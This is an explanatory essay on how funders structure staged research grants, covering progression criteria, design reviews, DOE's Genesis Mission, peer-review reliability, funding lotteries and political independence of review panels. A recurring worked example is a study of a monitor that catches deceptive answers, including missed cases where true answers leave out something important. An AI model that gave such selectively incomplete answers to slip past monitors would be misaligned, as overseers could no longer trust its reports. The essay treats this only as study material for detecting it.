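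The team could open 30 hospitals instead of 20, which would bring in 378 patients over 18 months at 0.7 per hospital per month. It could keep 20 hospitals and recruit for 27 months instead of 18. Or it could look into why patients say no. If many refuse because the trial requires four hospital visits, and two of these could be phone calls, recruitment might rise to 0.9 per hospital per month. The team would then need 24 hospitals, which would bring in about 389 patients in the time left.

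Each of these revised designs has its own cost. Adding hospitals means paying for more contracts and training, and a nine-month extension means paying salaries for longer. The team can only guess how patients will respond to the change in visits, so the funder might accept that change on condition that the team reports its recruitment again six months later. An ethics board would also have to approve the new protocol before the hospitals used it. If the team changed the treatment itself or the main outcome, it might no longer be able to combine data from the first 42 patients with the rest, and the trial would lose the main advantage of an internal pilot.

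The red band begins where fixing recruitment looks unrealistic. With 35 patients in the pilot, the team would need about 37 hospitals to finish on time, nearly twice as many as it had planned. The boundary is not exact, because even if patients join independently of one another, a count of 42 patients is compatible with a true six-month average between about 30 and 57, which runs from red almost to green. The bands therefore work better as a guide to judgement than as an automatic rule. In the UK, a steering committee with independent members usually considers the figures and advises, and the funder decides.

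The deception study could use the same system. The funder might treat 160 or more detections as green, 120 to 159 as amber and anything lower as red. If the monitor caught 130, the team would have to examine the 70 it missed. If most were of one type, such as true answers that left out something important, the team could propose a second stage built around that type.

### When an outside panel judges the revised design

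Progression criteria work when a few numbers can cover what the funder needs to know. A telescope or a research ship has thousands of parts, and its designers expect to change many of them before construction starts. For large facilities like these, NSF has outside experts review the current design at the end of each of three design phases.

In the conceptual design review, the panel considers what the facility must do, whether the proposed design could do it, and what the main risks and likely costs are. By the preliminary design review, the team's design must be detailed enough to support a firm scope, schedule and budget, including an allowance for possible problems. NSF can use that budget to ask Congress for construction money. In the final design review, the panel checks whether the project is ready to build, with detailed plans and many prices based on suppliers' quotes.

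A team can bring a quite different design to each review. The panel judges whether the current design will meet the project's goals at the proposed price, and does not have to check whether the team did what it promised two years earlier. Judging a design and its price is harder than checking whether recruitment reached 25%, so NSF needs engineers, cost specialists and people who have managed large projects as well as scientists. Under NSF's policy on cost overruns, a project that exceeds its agreed budget and uses up its allowance generally has to give up part of its scope, so the budget's reviewers at the preliminary stage have a large influence on what NSF eventually builds.

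The panels advise NSF, which makes the decision, and its governing body, the National Science Board, must authorise construction. A good review therefore doesn't guarantee further funding, just as meeting a milestone doesn't at NIH. The Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope, planned for Hawaii, had both been through preliminary design review by early 2023. In 2024 the board recommended that NSF spend no more than $1.6 billion on giant telescopes, roughly enough for one. In 2025, after both teams had waited about two years for a decision, NSF moved the Giant Magellan on to final design but did not advance the Thirty Meter Telescope.

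A review process designed for telescopes would be too elaborate for a £600,000 grant, but a small version would be cheap. Three outside experts could read a ten-page report and a five-page revised design, then question the team for an afternoon. If each worked for two days at £500 a day, they would cost £3,000 in total, less than 1% of the £450,000 at stake. The delay would probably cost more than the fees. The deception team spends £12,500 a month, so a four-week wait for a date that suited all three reviewers would be expensive if the team had to stand idle.

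The funder also has to choose between recalling the original panel and appointing a new one. The original members know why they asked for outside writers and can tell whether the team has kept to the spirit of that condition. But they chose the project, and may be reluctant to conclude that they chose badly. Keeping one of them and adding two newcomers would preserve some of that knowledge while giving the panel a majority who did not choose the project.

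### When the team has to compete again

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has added a competition to the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI to speed up science and energy research. DOE's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (March 2026) set out two sizes of award. Phase I teams receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II teams receive $6 million to $15 million over three years.

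Phase I teams in DOE's Genesis Mission have to build a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether it has an advantage. According to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), last updated in April, each team faces a decision after six months on whether to continue. Passing only makes a team eligible to apply for Phase II. DOE expects to select only "a small fraction" of Phase I teams for Phase II, and the other projects will end. Funding for a given subject in 2027 also depends on Congress. The US small-business research programme also requires first-stage grantees to apply again for the second stage.

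The competition gives teams much more room to change their design than NIH's phased awards do. Phase I teams can merge, drop members, bring in new researchers and add subjects from the call. US universities, companies, non-profits and DOE's national laboratories can lead a project, while foreign institutions can only join one. A Phase I team must include partners from at least two of three groups (national laboratories, industry, and universities or non-profits). Some teams will have to change their membership for Phase II, which requires at least one national laboratory and at least one company. For example, a university and a laboratory that win a Phase I award together cannot enter Phase II until they find a company. The company need not receive DOE money, but it must make a defined intellectual contribution.

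Phase II applications are currently due before the six-month review can take place. DOE announced its first 278 projects on 22 July, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), and still had to negotiate the awards, so the review cannot happen before late January 2027. But DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the web page for the call, gives 17 December 2026 as the deadline for these teams' Phase II applications. Unless DOE moves the deadline, the teams will have to plan a three-year project after less than five months of work. Reviewers will then have to judge early results and, to a large extent, the promise of the proposed work, much as they do in an ordinary grant competition.

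In 2026, teams that believed they had already met the Phase I goals could apply directly for Phase II. In October, DOE awarded $159 million to 12 Phase II projects, according to ExecutiveGov's trade press report *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Two other projects had received Phase II awards earlier. None of the 14 can have gone through the six-month review, because the first Phase I teams had not yet been working for six months.

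Selection for Phase II will have to be narrow. DOE's *News from the Department of Energy* lists 297 projects in the programme's first year, about 283 of them in Phase I. If one in ten of those advanced and each received $10 million, Phase II would cost about $280 million, almost as much as DOE originally set aside for the whole call. Even a team with excellent results will therefore probably not advance, though some may do so by joining another team.

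In a new competition, reviewers with 50 applications have to judge whether a project is better than the others. This protects against a weakness of the other gates, where programme staff tend to consider whether a single project is good enough to continue and may find it hard to say no after working with the team for a year. DOE still has some discretion in choosing between projects, and in April it added the availability of computing resources to the factors it may consider.

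A drawback of this design is that every team has to write a second full application while it is supposed to be doing the research, and most of those applications will be rejected. Competing teams also have a reason to keep useful results from one another until the winners are known. A funder that expects to reject nine teams in ten will pay to start many promising projects that nobody finishes, and it will get little from them unless their first-stage results are useful on their own.

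### Who pays the staff while the funder decides?

Universities often hire researchers for as long as a grant lasts. If the first stage ends on 31 December and the funder decides on the next stage in February, somebody has to pay them in January or they will leave.

A funding gap can open even when everyone keeps to the timetable. Suppose the deception team applied for its second stage 60 days before its money ran out, as NINDS usually requires, and the funder took about 14 weeks, the time NIH allowed itself in the 2018 behaviour programme. The team would be without funds for more than five weeks, at a cost of about £16,000. Its members would probably have started looking for other jobs well before that, and a university that has to give three months' notice may have to warn them before the team has submitted its results. The project could therefore lose the only person who understood the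 monitor, even if it passed the gate.

The simplest way to avoid a gap in funding is to hold the review early. Genesis teams are reviewed six months into a nine-month award, so they have three months of funding left when the decision comes. But an early review gives reviewers fewer results to judge. DOE lets teams postpone the review by up to three months to finish experiments, and a team that used all of that time would have its review just as the original nine months ended. NIAID let teams apply for the second phase whenever they had met their milestones, and told them to apply at least two months before the end of a budget year to avoid a break in funding.

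A team that was not ready could ask NIAID for a single extension of up to 12 months, at no extra cost to the institute. This helps a project that has spent slowly, perhaps because it hired someone late, but a team that has already spent all its funding gets more time without more money.

Funders can also pay researchers while they wait for a decision. The deception study's funder could set aside £37,500 of the £450,000, enough for three months, and release it when the team submits its results, whatever the decision. The researchers could then carry on without a break if the project continues, or have time to write up what they found, pass on their data and look for work if it stops. Some universities keep bridging funds for the same purpose, though a small charity or a new research group may have no reserves. In clinical trials, hospitals often keep recruiting while the funder considers the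 pilot, because a hospital that stops may be slow to start again.

None of this helps much if the funder has no deadline for its decision. The SPICE team gave up its balloon while still waiting for permission. A funder that sets deadlines for its grantees can reasonably accept one for itself. It could agree to keep paying the grantees' salaries for each month its decision is late, which would give programme staff a reason to finish on time.

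## Do panel review and staged funding pick out better research?

Two experts who read the same proposal can score it very differently. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score and critique 25 applications using NIH's own procedure. The reviewers did not agree on which applications were better, either in their scores or in their written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed.

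Each reviewer was consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university news article. But the reviewers had no common scale, so one could list three weaknesses and give a good score while another listed three and gave a poor one.

In the same group's simulations, meeting as a panel settled such differences, but only within each panel. In their 2017 slides, Carnes and Pier put agreement within each panel at 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Different panels moved further apart, according to Hamilton. An applicant who hears that a panel was unanimous therefore learns little about what another panel would have decided.

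### Weak proposals are easier to spot than the best ones

NIH had funded all 25 of those applications, some at once and the rest after revision. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers can tell very good proposals from good ones, not whether they can reject bad ones.

Researchers measure agreement with a number called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. It runs from 0, when the scores are all noise, to 1, when every reviewer of a proposal gives it the same score. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from across the whole range of quality, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of

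*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For three reviewers, that gives a reliability of 0.61, which is respectable. But in the same sample, reliability fell to zero among the best-scored two-thirds of applications. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because when proposals are nearly equal in quality, the differences between their scores are mostly noise. The drop still matters, because a funder with money for one application in six has to choose within that group.

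NSF has lowered its minimum from three reviews to two. If its reviewers are about as consistent as NIH's, the same formula gives an average score a reliability of about 0.61 with three reviews and 0.51 with two.

In another, less encouraging experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had funded. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of only about 0.2, and a funder would have needed 12 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.5.

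The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is a Norwegian Registered Report that analyzed 134,991 reviews from four funders. The reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, while the reliability of an application's average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application, and the health foundation Dam would need 14.

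Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement among reviewers. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from the habits of particular reviewers, so a funder would gain little by retraining or dropping outliers. About 24% came from the applications, some of which divide people, and most of the rest had no identified source. Reviewers required to read in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more, which the researchers had not expected.

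Some disagreement among reviewers is useful. If a statistician marks the deception study down because 200 test cases are too few, and an engineer marks it up because the monitor is cheap to run, both can be right. Averaging their scores would hide these reasons, and the panel might then miss the chance to make a larger test a condition of approval. High agreement would not prove that the reviewers were right, because they could all share the same mistake. To find out whether a panel picks better research, someone has to track what the projects produce.

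### Do better scores go with more productive research?

In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared panel scores with research output for 137,215 standard project grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that credited each grant within five years, later citations to those papers, and patents that drew on the work. The panel scores were percentiles, where 5 means that the panel placed the application in its best 5%.

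Grants with scores about ten points worse had 19% fewer citations and 15% fewer papers. Reputation could explain some of that difference, since famous scientists may win both good scores and many citations. So Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and university. Grants scored ten points worse still had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The gap was widest for the most successful work, with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers seemed to have learned something from the proposals that a CV could not have told them.

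A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in output. If one grant were picked from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

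Both results can be true. Li and Agha measured how average output changes as scores get worse, and they had enough grants to detect a modest slope in very scattered data. Fang and colleagues measured how well scores identify individual productive grants. They also found that a score ten percentile points worse went with nearly 100 fewer citations. But the average grant in the full data set had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 100 is small compared with the variation between grants.

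A slope this weak is more useful to a funder that makes many grants, like NIH, than to a small foundation. Suppose one funder backs ten projects and another backs ten that scored ten points worse. By a rough calculation from these figures, the first would get more citations only about two times in three, because one heavily cited paper can outweigh all the others. With a thousand grants each, the first would almost always be ahead.

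The two studies also differ in their range of scores and their adjustments. Li and Agha included grants with much worse scores, where weak proposals are easier to recognise. Fang and colleagues did not adjust for the year of award, and they suspected that rising citation rates and tighter funding had made the link look stronger than it was. They also cited two smaller NIH studies, of more than 400 and of 1,492 grants, in which scores and output were not correlated. The findings partly agree for the best scores, since the re-analysis found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest. They differ mainly for scores from 3 to 20, where most funding decisions now fall.

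Neither study could measure what the applications NIH turned down would have produced. Both also judge research by papers and citations, which favor fashionable results over careful negative ones. The scientists who cite a paper belong to the same community as the reviewers, so any tastes they share would make the reviewers seem better at picking out good research than they are.

About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than 50, so NIH staff must have made an exception to fund them. Those grants did better than their scores predicted, which suggests that staff sometimes know something the panel has missed. This is weak support for staff discretion, because the cases were few and chosen for unusual reasons.

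### Close experts and novel proposals

A panel can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and adding reviewers will not fix that. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for two such biases by running part of a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, giving 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

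Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant reviewers. Because the assignment was random, closeness itself probably lowered the scores. The researchers think that experts notice more faults in work they know well, and they found no sign that reviewers were marking down their rivals. Using only the closest experts would have changed the average proposal's ranking by more than 30 places.

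This is a problem for any panel that covers several fields. If specialists in monitoring review the deception study while generalists review a competing proposal, the deception study may lose because its reviewers understand it better. A funder can reduce the problem by giving every proposal a similar mix of specialists and generalists.

Highly novel proposals also scored lower, though a little novelty raised scores. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty and keep everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse bets on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down. The reviewers also saw only short, early-stage ideas at a single institution, and might have scored some differently if they had seen a full plan with pilot data.

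By contrast, Li and Agha found that better scores were most strongly linked to papers at the very top of the citation rankings. But they studied only funded proposals, and a panel could rank those well while still rejecting the strangest ideas.

### Lotteries and applicants who review one another

If reviewers can separate weak applications from strong ones but cannot rank the strong ones, a funder could ask them only to screen out the weak and then choose among the rest at random. Fang and Casadevall argued for this in *Research Funding*, which proposed a modified lottery for NIH. A funder that picked at random from the top 20% of applications, instead of taking the top 10%, would worsen the average score of its grants by about five points and, based on Li and Agha's estimates, lose perhaps 8% of their citations. But panels could stop arguing over fine distinctions, and applicants would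 know that luck had played a part.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used such a lottery for its small grants since 2022. Its fellows decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and grants then go to a random selection of those. Thomas, Barnett and Emond report in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* that applications rose after the change, most of all among Asian and British Asian researchers. That would matter to a funder who wants a wider pool of applicants, but the rise could have other causes, and it does not show whether the research improved.

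A lottery can also help measure the effect of funding, because it creates two groups of researchers who differ only by chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has run one since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compared its winners and losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. If their output varied as much as in the NIH data, a study of that size could detect only a very large effect. A trial comparing a lottery with a panel would face the same difficulty, and for many outcomes it would have to be larger and more expensive than funders expect.

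Other funders have been testing review by applicants. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes how the foundation, a private German funder, had applicants and its usual panel judge the same proposals in its 2024 round. The two selections overlapped only in part, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025). Given the results on reliability, two ordinary panels might also have overlapped only in part. A funder can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method without a second panel for comparison.

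The clearest benefit so far of having applicants review each other's proposals is speed. UKRI's pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. In a survey, 84% of the applicants agreed that reviewing had widened their knowledge of the field. The Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* notes that funders in the US and the Netherlands have also tried this kind of review. But applicants have a reason to mark down their competitors.

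Funders can limit that risk by letting applicants narrow the field without making the final choice. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* describes a £5 million biosciences scheme in 2025–26 in which applicants' reviews identified the most competitive proposals and an independent panel then assessed them. UKRI has also agreed to lead a test in which staff in the participating schemes will predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. The predictions will not affect the outcome, and researchers will compare them with the reviewers' decisions. In slides describing the experiment, Stafford (2026) asks for schemes that will finish by the end of the year. The test will show whether staff can predict what reviewers decide, but the studies above suggest that reviewers' decisions are themselves an unreliable standard.

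All these trials change how a funder makes its initial choice of grants. The changes can make that choice cheaper, faster or fairer, but the people choosing still have only a proposal to judge.

### What a second look is worth

Times Higher Education reports that UKRI plans to make more use of review stages when deciding whether to keep supporting a project. The rationale for staged funding is that a cheap first stage can provide information that reviewers couldn't get from more reading. Whether staging is worthwhile depends on the chance of success, the cost of each stage, the accuracy of the review and the time it takes.

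Suppose a project costs £1 million, with £200,000 for the first stage and £800,000 for the second. It has a 30% chance of success, and success would be worth £3 million. If the funder commits the whole sum at once, it can expect £900,000 of value, which is £100,000 less than it spends, so it should refuse to fund the project on those terms.

Adding a gate can make it worthwhile to start projects that the funder should otherwise turn down. Suppose the gate passes 80% of the projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. Out of 100 such projects, 30 would succeed if completed. The first stages of all 100 cost £20 million. The gate passes 24 of the 30 that would succeed and 14 of the 70 that would fail, and finishing these 38 costs another £30.4 million. The 24 successes are worth £72 million, so the funder gains £21.6 million, or £216,000 per project started.

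The gain comes from stopping 56 bad projects, which saves £44.8 million. The gate also wrongly stops six good ones. Each would have returned £3 million for a further £800,000, so those mistakes cost £13.2 million.

| Chance of success | How the funder pays | Expected gain per project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | All at once | −£100,000 |
| 30% | Gate passes 80% of good and 20% of bad projects | £216,000 |
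| 30% | Gate passes 60% of good and 40% of bad projects | −£28,000 |
| 30% | 80/20 gate, and delay cuts the value of success by 30% | £0 |
| 50% | All at once | £500,000 |
| 50% | 80/20 gate | £600,000 |
| 50% | 80/20 gate, and delay cuts the value of success by 20% | £360,000 |

The funder's return depends heavily on the gate's accuracy. With the 60/40 gate, the funder makes a loss again, though a smaller one than if it had paid for everything at once. If the gate decided by coin toss, the funder would lose £150,000 per project, which is more than it would lose with no gate. The return also depends on the cost of the first stage. If the team had to spend £400,000 before it had anything to show, leaving £600,000 for the rest, the funder would gain only £92,000 with the 80/20 gate.

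Delay can cancel the whole benefit of staged funding. At a 30% chance of success, the 80/20 gate has no net benefit if waiting reduces the value of the result by 30%. That would be a large loss for most research, but it is more plausible in AI safety, where a test built around one model may be out of date within a year.

A gate is less useful when a project is likely to succeed. At a 50% chance of success, the 80/20 gate improves on outright funding by only £100,000, and a delay that reduced the value by about 8% would cancel that advantage. Above a chance of roughly 59%, the funder does better to pay for the whole project upfront, even if the gate causes no delay. A funder that puts every grant through the same gate will waste time and money on the projects most likely to succeed. It should reserve gates for projects that look doubtful, cost little to start and cost a lot to finish.

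These figures assume that the gate's accuracy is known, but in practice nobody knows it. A funder can count how many continued projects failed, but not how many stopped ones would have succeeded, because stopped projects rarely go ahead. It could estimate this by continuing to fund a few of the stopped projects, chosen at random. In the example, the gate stops 62 projects, of which six would have succeeded. Continuing ten of the 62 would cost £8 million and probably produce about one success. Few funders would pay that much to check their own judgement, although smaller grants would make it more affordable.

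Reviewers who can see a year of results will probably judge a project better than reviewers who have only a plan. But reviewers deciding whether to continue a grant still score projects by reading documents, so their scores will probably have some of the same noise as those in a first review.

### Evidence from staged programmes

The best evidence on staged funding comes from the US small-business research programme. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied companies that applied to the Department of Energy's part of it. A first-phase grant was worth about $150,000, and winners could later apply for a second-phase grant of about $1 million. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded them from the top until the awards ran out. Howell compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which should have been much alike apart from the grant.

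The small first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and increased its citation-weighted patents by at least 30%. Companies that were short of money benefited most. Howell concluded that the grant worked by paying for a prototype, more than by signalling to investors that the government approved.

The second phase was several times larger but seemed to do much less, with no clear effect on venture capital and only a modest effect on patents. One reason is that more than a third of first-phase winners never applied for it. Some had already found private investors and did not need to enter another government competition. The second-phase applicants were therefore partly companies that investors had passed over.

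Any funder with a slow or demanding gate runs that risk. If the deception team gets striking results in its first year, a company may hire its members before the funder decides whether to fund a second, leaving the funder to choose among teams that nobody else wanted.

Howell's comparison supports small first grants, but it can't show that staging was better than paying the full grant at once, because no group of companies received the full sum at the start. It also describes companies near the cut-off, whose success she measured by investment, patents and revenue. An academic team with no product to sell might respond differently.

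ARPA-E manages its projects more closely. In *Know When to Fold 'Em*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal records to track what staff did after making an award. Staff often rewrote milestones and changed budgets and end dates as results came in, and they stopped some projects early. Much of this work was redesign, which the calculation above leaves out. If redesign at a gate can turn some of the 70 failing projects into successes, the gate is worth more than its accuracy alone would suggest.

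But Goldstein and Kearney's study describes how an agency handles risk, and has no comparison group of similar projects that staff left alone. The people who rated a project's progress were also close to the decisions about its future, so a link between poor progress and a shorter grant shows that the agency acted on its own ratings, but not that the ratings were right. We also can't observe what the stopped projects would have achieved.

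Neither programme compared similar projects randomly assigned to staged or unstaged funding, which is the comparison a funder would most want. NIH's phased awards, where staff decide on the second phase, would be a good place to try it.

### The case for tolerating early failure

So far, we have assumed that the team carries on with the same research whatever the funder does. Gustavo Manso questioned this assumption in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, a worker can use a familiar method or try a new one that may or may not be better. The worker can find out only by trying the new method, and the knowledge is useful later.

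Suppose, for example, that a known method works half the time, and that a new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. A team with two years could use the known method twice and expect 1.0 successes. If it instead tried the new method in the first year and went back to the known one only if that failed, it would expect 1.1. But the new method has only a 40% chance of succeeding in the first year, against 50% for the known one. A funder that ends grants after a bad first year would therefore push the team towards the known method, even though trying the new one first is better over two years.

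Manso worked out which contracts would encourage people to explore. These contracts pay little for early success, sometimes even reward early failure, and pay well for later success. A funder may also have to commit to continuing in cases where it would rather stop after seeing the early results. The model's conclusions are deduced from its assumptions, so they show how a funding gate could do harm, but not how often one does.

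The same thing can happen in the worked example. The ambitious project has a 38% chance of getting through the 80/20 gate. Suppose the team could instead propose a safe version that is certain to succeed but worth only £1.1 million, and that has an 80% chance of getting through. A team that is mainly worried about its jobs will choose the safe version, and the funder's expected gain will drop from £216,000 to £40,000. The gate would be as accurate as before, but the projects submitted to it would be less ambitious.

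*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, a recipe and a price. Their starting strategy made a reasonable profit, but a better location was available. Some participants received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits in every round, and some a share of the profits in the last ten rounds only.

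By the end, about 80% of the people paid only for later profits were at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for profits in every round. In other versions of the experiment, the threat of ending the game early for poor results discouraged people from exploring, and a guaranteed payment to those whose game ended early partly offset this effect.

Participants were randomly assigned to their contracts, so the difference in pay very probably caused the difference in behaviour. But the task was an hour of simulated lemonade selling, which has little in common with three years of research. The experiment also measured only whether people found the better strategy, whereas a funder also has to pay for the exploration that leads nowhere.

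In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US charity, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH funding. Hughes funds people rather than projects. Its investigators have about five years before a review, the first review is fairly forgiving, and those who lose their appointment get money to wind down. An ordinary NIH grant pays for a specified project, lasts three to five years and is hard to renew without results. The study gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the Hughes group, and tracked how each scientist's output changed over time.

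After their appointment, Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that rank in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new subjects more often and published more papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier work. One would expect more successes and more failures from people taking greater risks.

The Hughes study is the best real-world evidence for tolerating failure, but it compares two funding packages that differ in several ways. Hughes investigators also had more freedom, more prestige and in many cases more money, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of gentler review. The institute picks people it expects to do well, and it may have seen promise that does not show up in a publication record. The scientists in both groups were already among the best of their generation, so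 a funder can't assume that an average team would use five unsupervised years as well.

Hughes does review its investigators, with the help of outside scientists, and it ends some appointments. The study is therefore an argument against early, unforgiving gates more than against gates in general. A funder could apply the same thinking to a project grant by asking at the first gate what the team has learned, and asking later whether the method works.

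It could also soften the penalty for failing. Suppose the funder in the worked example gave every stopped team £50,000 to finish its analysis and look for other work, like the bridging money described earlier for the deception study. With 62 of every 100 teams stopped, this would cost £31,000 per project and leave an expected gain of £185,000. That is far more than the £40,000 the funder could expect if its teams had chosen the safe version for fear of the gate.

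## How can a panel stay independent of a government that pays for the research?

In the cases described so far, the people deciding whether a project continues have stopped it because of its results. A government can also stop a project, or refuse to fund it in the first place, because an official dislikes the subject. It can also fund a project that no reviewer has seen.

Governments have good reasons to want some control over research grants. The money is public, and voters can remove a minister but not a reviewer. Most systems therefore leave some decisions to politicians and keep them out of others. Which decisions politicians make varies from system to system.

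### Two reviews at NIH

US law requires NIH to get outside review of research grant applications, and federal regulations set out how. A scientific review officer, who is an NIH employee, runs each panel, recruits the reviewers, assigns the applications, checks for conflicts of interest and writes up the discussion. A programme officer, who advises applicants and later manages the grant, can listen to the meeting but does not score applications. Programme officers get to know the applicants and have hopes for their field, so if they also chose the reviewers, they could pick people likely to agree with them.

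No more than a quarter of a panel's members may be federal employees. After the panel scores an application, the application goes to the advisory council of the NIH institute that would fund it. About two-thirds of a council's appointed members come from science and health, and the rest represent the public. The council seldom reconsiders the panel's scientific judgement, and mostly considers whether the work fits the institute's needs. An institute cannot make a grant with direct costs above $50,000 unless its council has recommended it.

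Political appointees still have a lot of influence. The president chooses NIH's director, with the Senate's approval, and the health secretary appoints the members of most councils. Institute directors can pass over any application, however well it scored. The two reviewing bodies can block a grant but cannot award one, so the law makes it hard for an official to fund a friend's weak proposal but fairly easy to refuse a strong proposal from a critic.

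### The Haldane principle

In the UK, the Haldane principle lets ministers choose between subjects but not between individual projects. It is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired a government committee on the organisation of ministries in 1918. The historian David Edgerton has argued that politicians attached the idea to Haldane's report only in the 1960s. The principle had no statutory force until the Higher Education and Research Act 2017.

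Section 103 of the UK's Higher Education and Research Act 2017 defines the Haldane principle as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after evaluating their quality and likely impact, "such as a peer review process". The minister must take this principle into account when giving UKRI money for its seven research councils or directing how UKRI spends that money.

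The protection is weaker than it sounds. A duty to "have regard" obliges a minister to consider the principle, but a court would probably not intervene just because the minister gave it little weight. The definition requires an evaluation before the final decision, but does not specify who picks the reviewers or who makes that decision. It covers decisions on proposals, which may not include stopping a grant already under way. Ministers also appoint UKRI's chair, chief executive and council heads.

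A minister who respects the principle can still end a line of research by closing the programme that pays for it. But closing a programme is a public act that affects everyone in the field, so it is harder to use against one researcher.

### Who has to leave the room

Conflict-of-interest rules cover reviewers who stand to gain or lose from a decision. Under NIH's regulations, a reviewer has a conflict if they could receive any financial benefit from the application, or if they receive more than $10,000 a year from the applicant's institution or lead researcher. Working for that institution, or negotiating for a job there, normally counts too. The rules also cover the interests of the reviewer's close relatives and professional associates, including anyone the reviewer has worked with in the past three years.

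Reviewers declare such interests before they see the applications in detail, and certify after the meeting that they kept to the rules. A reviewer who has a conflict with an application leaves the room while the panel discusses it, and does not score it. If a regular member of a panel applies for a grant, another panel must review the application, because colleagues who meet several times a year may not be objective about one another. NIH's director can waive a conflict if there is no other practical way to get the expertise and the conflict is not serious enough to compromise the advice.

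NSF reviewers must disclose anyone they have worked with on a project or paper in the past 48 months, and they must disclose a former doctoral supervisor no matter how long ago the supervision ended. If a reviewer of the deception study had written a paper with the team's leader three and a half years ago, NSF would treat that as a potential conflict, but NIH's three-year rule would not cover it. A longer period excludes more reviewers with ties to applicants, but in a small field it may also exclude most of the people who understand the proposal.

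Fixed terms also help. Regular NIH panel members usually serve four years, as do most council members, and their terms end at different times. A new administration therefore inherits reviewers it did not choose, though it could dismiss them or not replace them when they leave.

None of these rules covers an official who wants a project to fail for political reasons, because the official has no shares to declare and has written no papers with the applicant. Recusal protects a decision from reviewers' private interests. Protecting it from the people who appoint the reviewers requires a different safeguard.

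### How the Texas cancer institute lost its reviewers

In 2007, Texas voters approved up to $3 billion in state bonds for cancer research, and the state set up the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas to award the money. Its first chief scientific officer, the Nobel laureate Alfred Gilman, recruited reviewers from outside Texas so that none of them would work for an applicant. Another laureate, Phillip Sharp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the council that combined their recommendations. The state's political leaders chose most of the oversight committee, which voted on the awards.

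In March 2012, the committee approved about $20 million for a project in Houston to turn discoveries into cancer drugs. MD Anderson Cancer Center and Rice University would run it. One of the project's leaders, Lynda Chin, was married to MD Anderson's president. The plan had received a commercial review but not a scientific one. Around the same time, the institute held back a group of research grants that Gilman's reviewers had already recommended.

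Gilman announced in May that he would resign, and he left in October. Sharp, most of the review council and dozens of other reviewers also left, some accusing the institute of favouritism. By then, MD Anderson had agreed to resubmit the project for scientific review.

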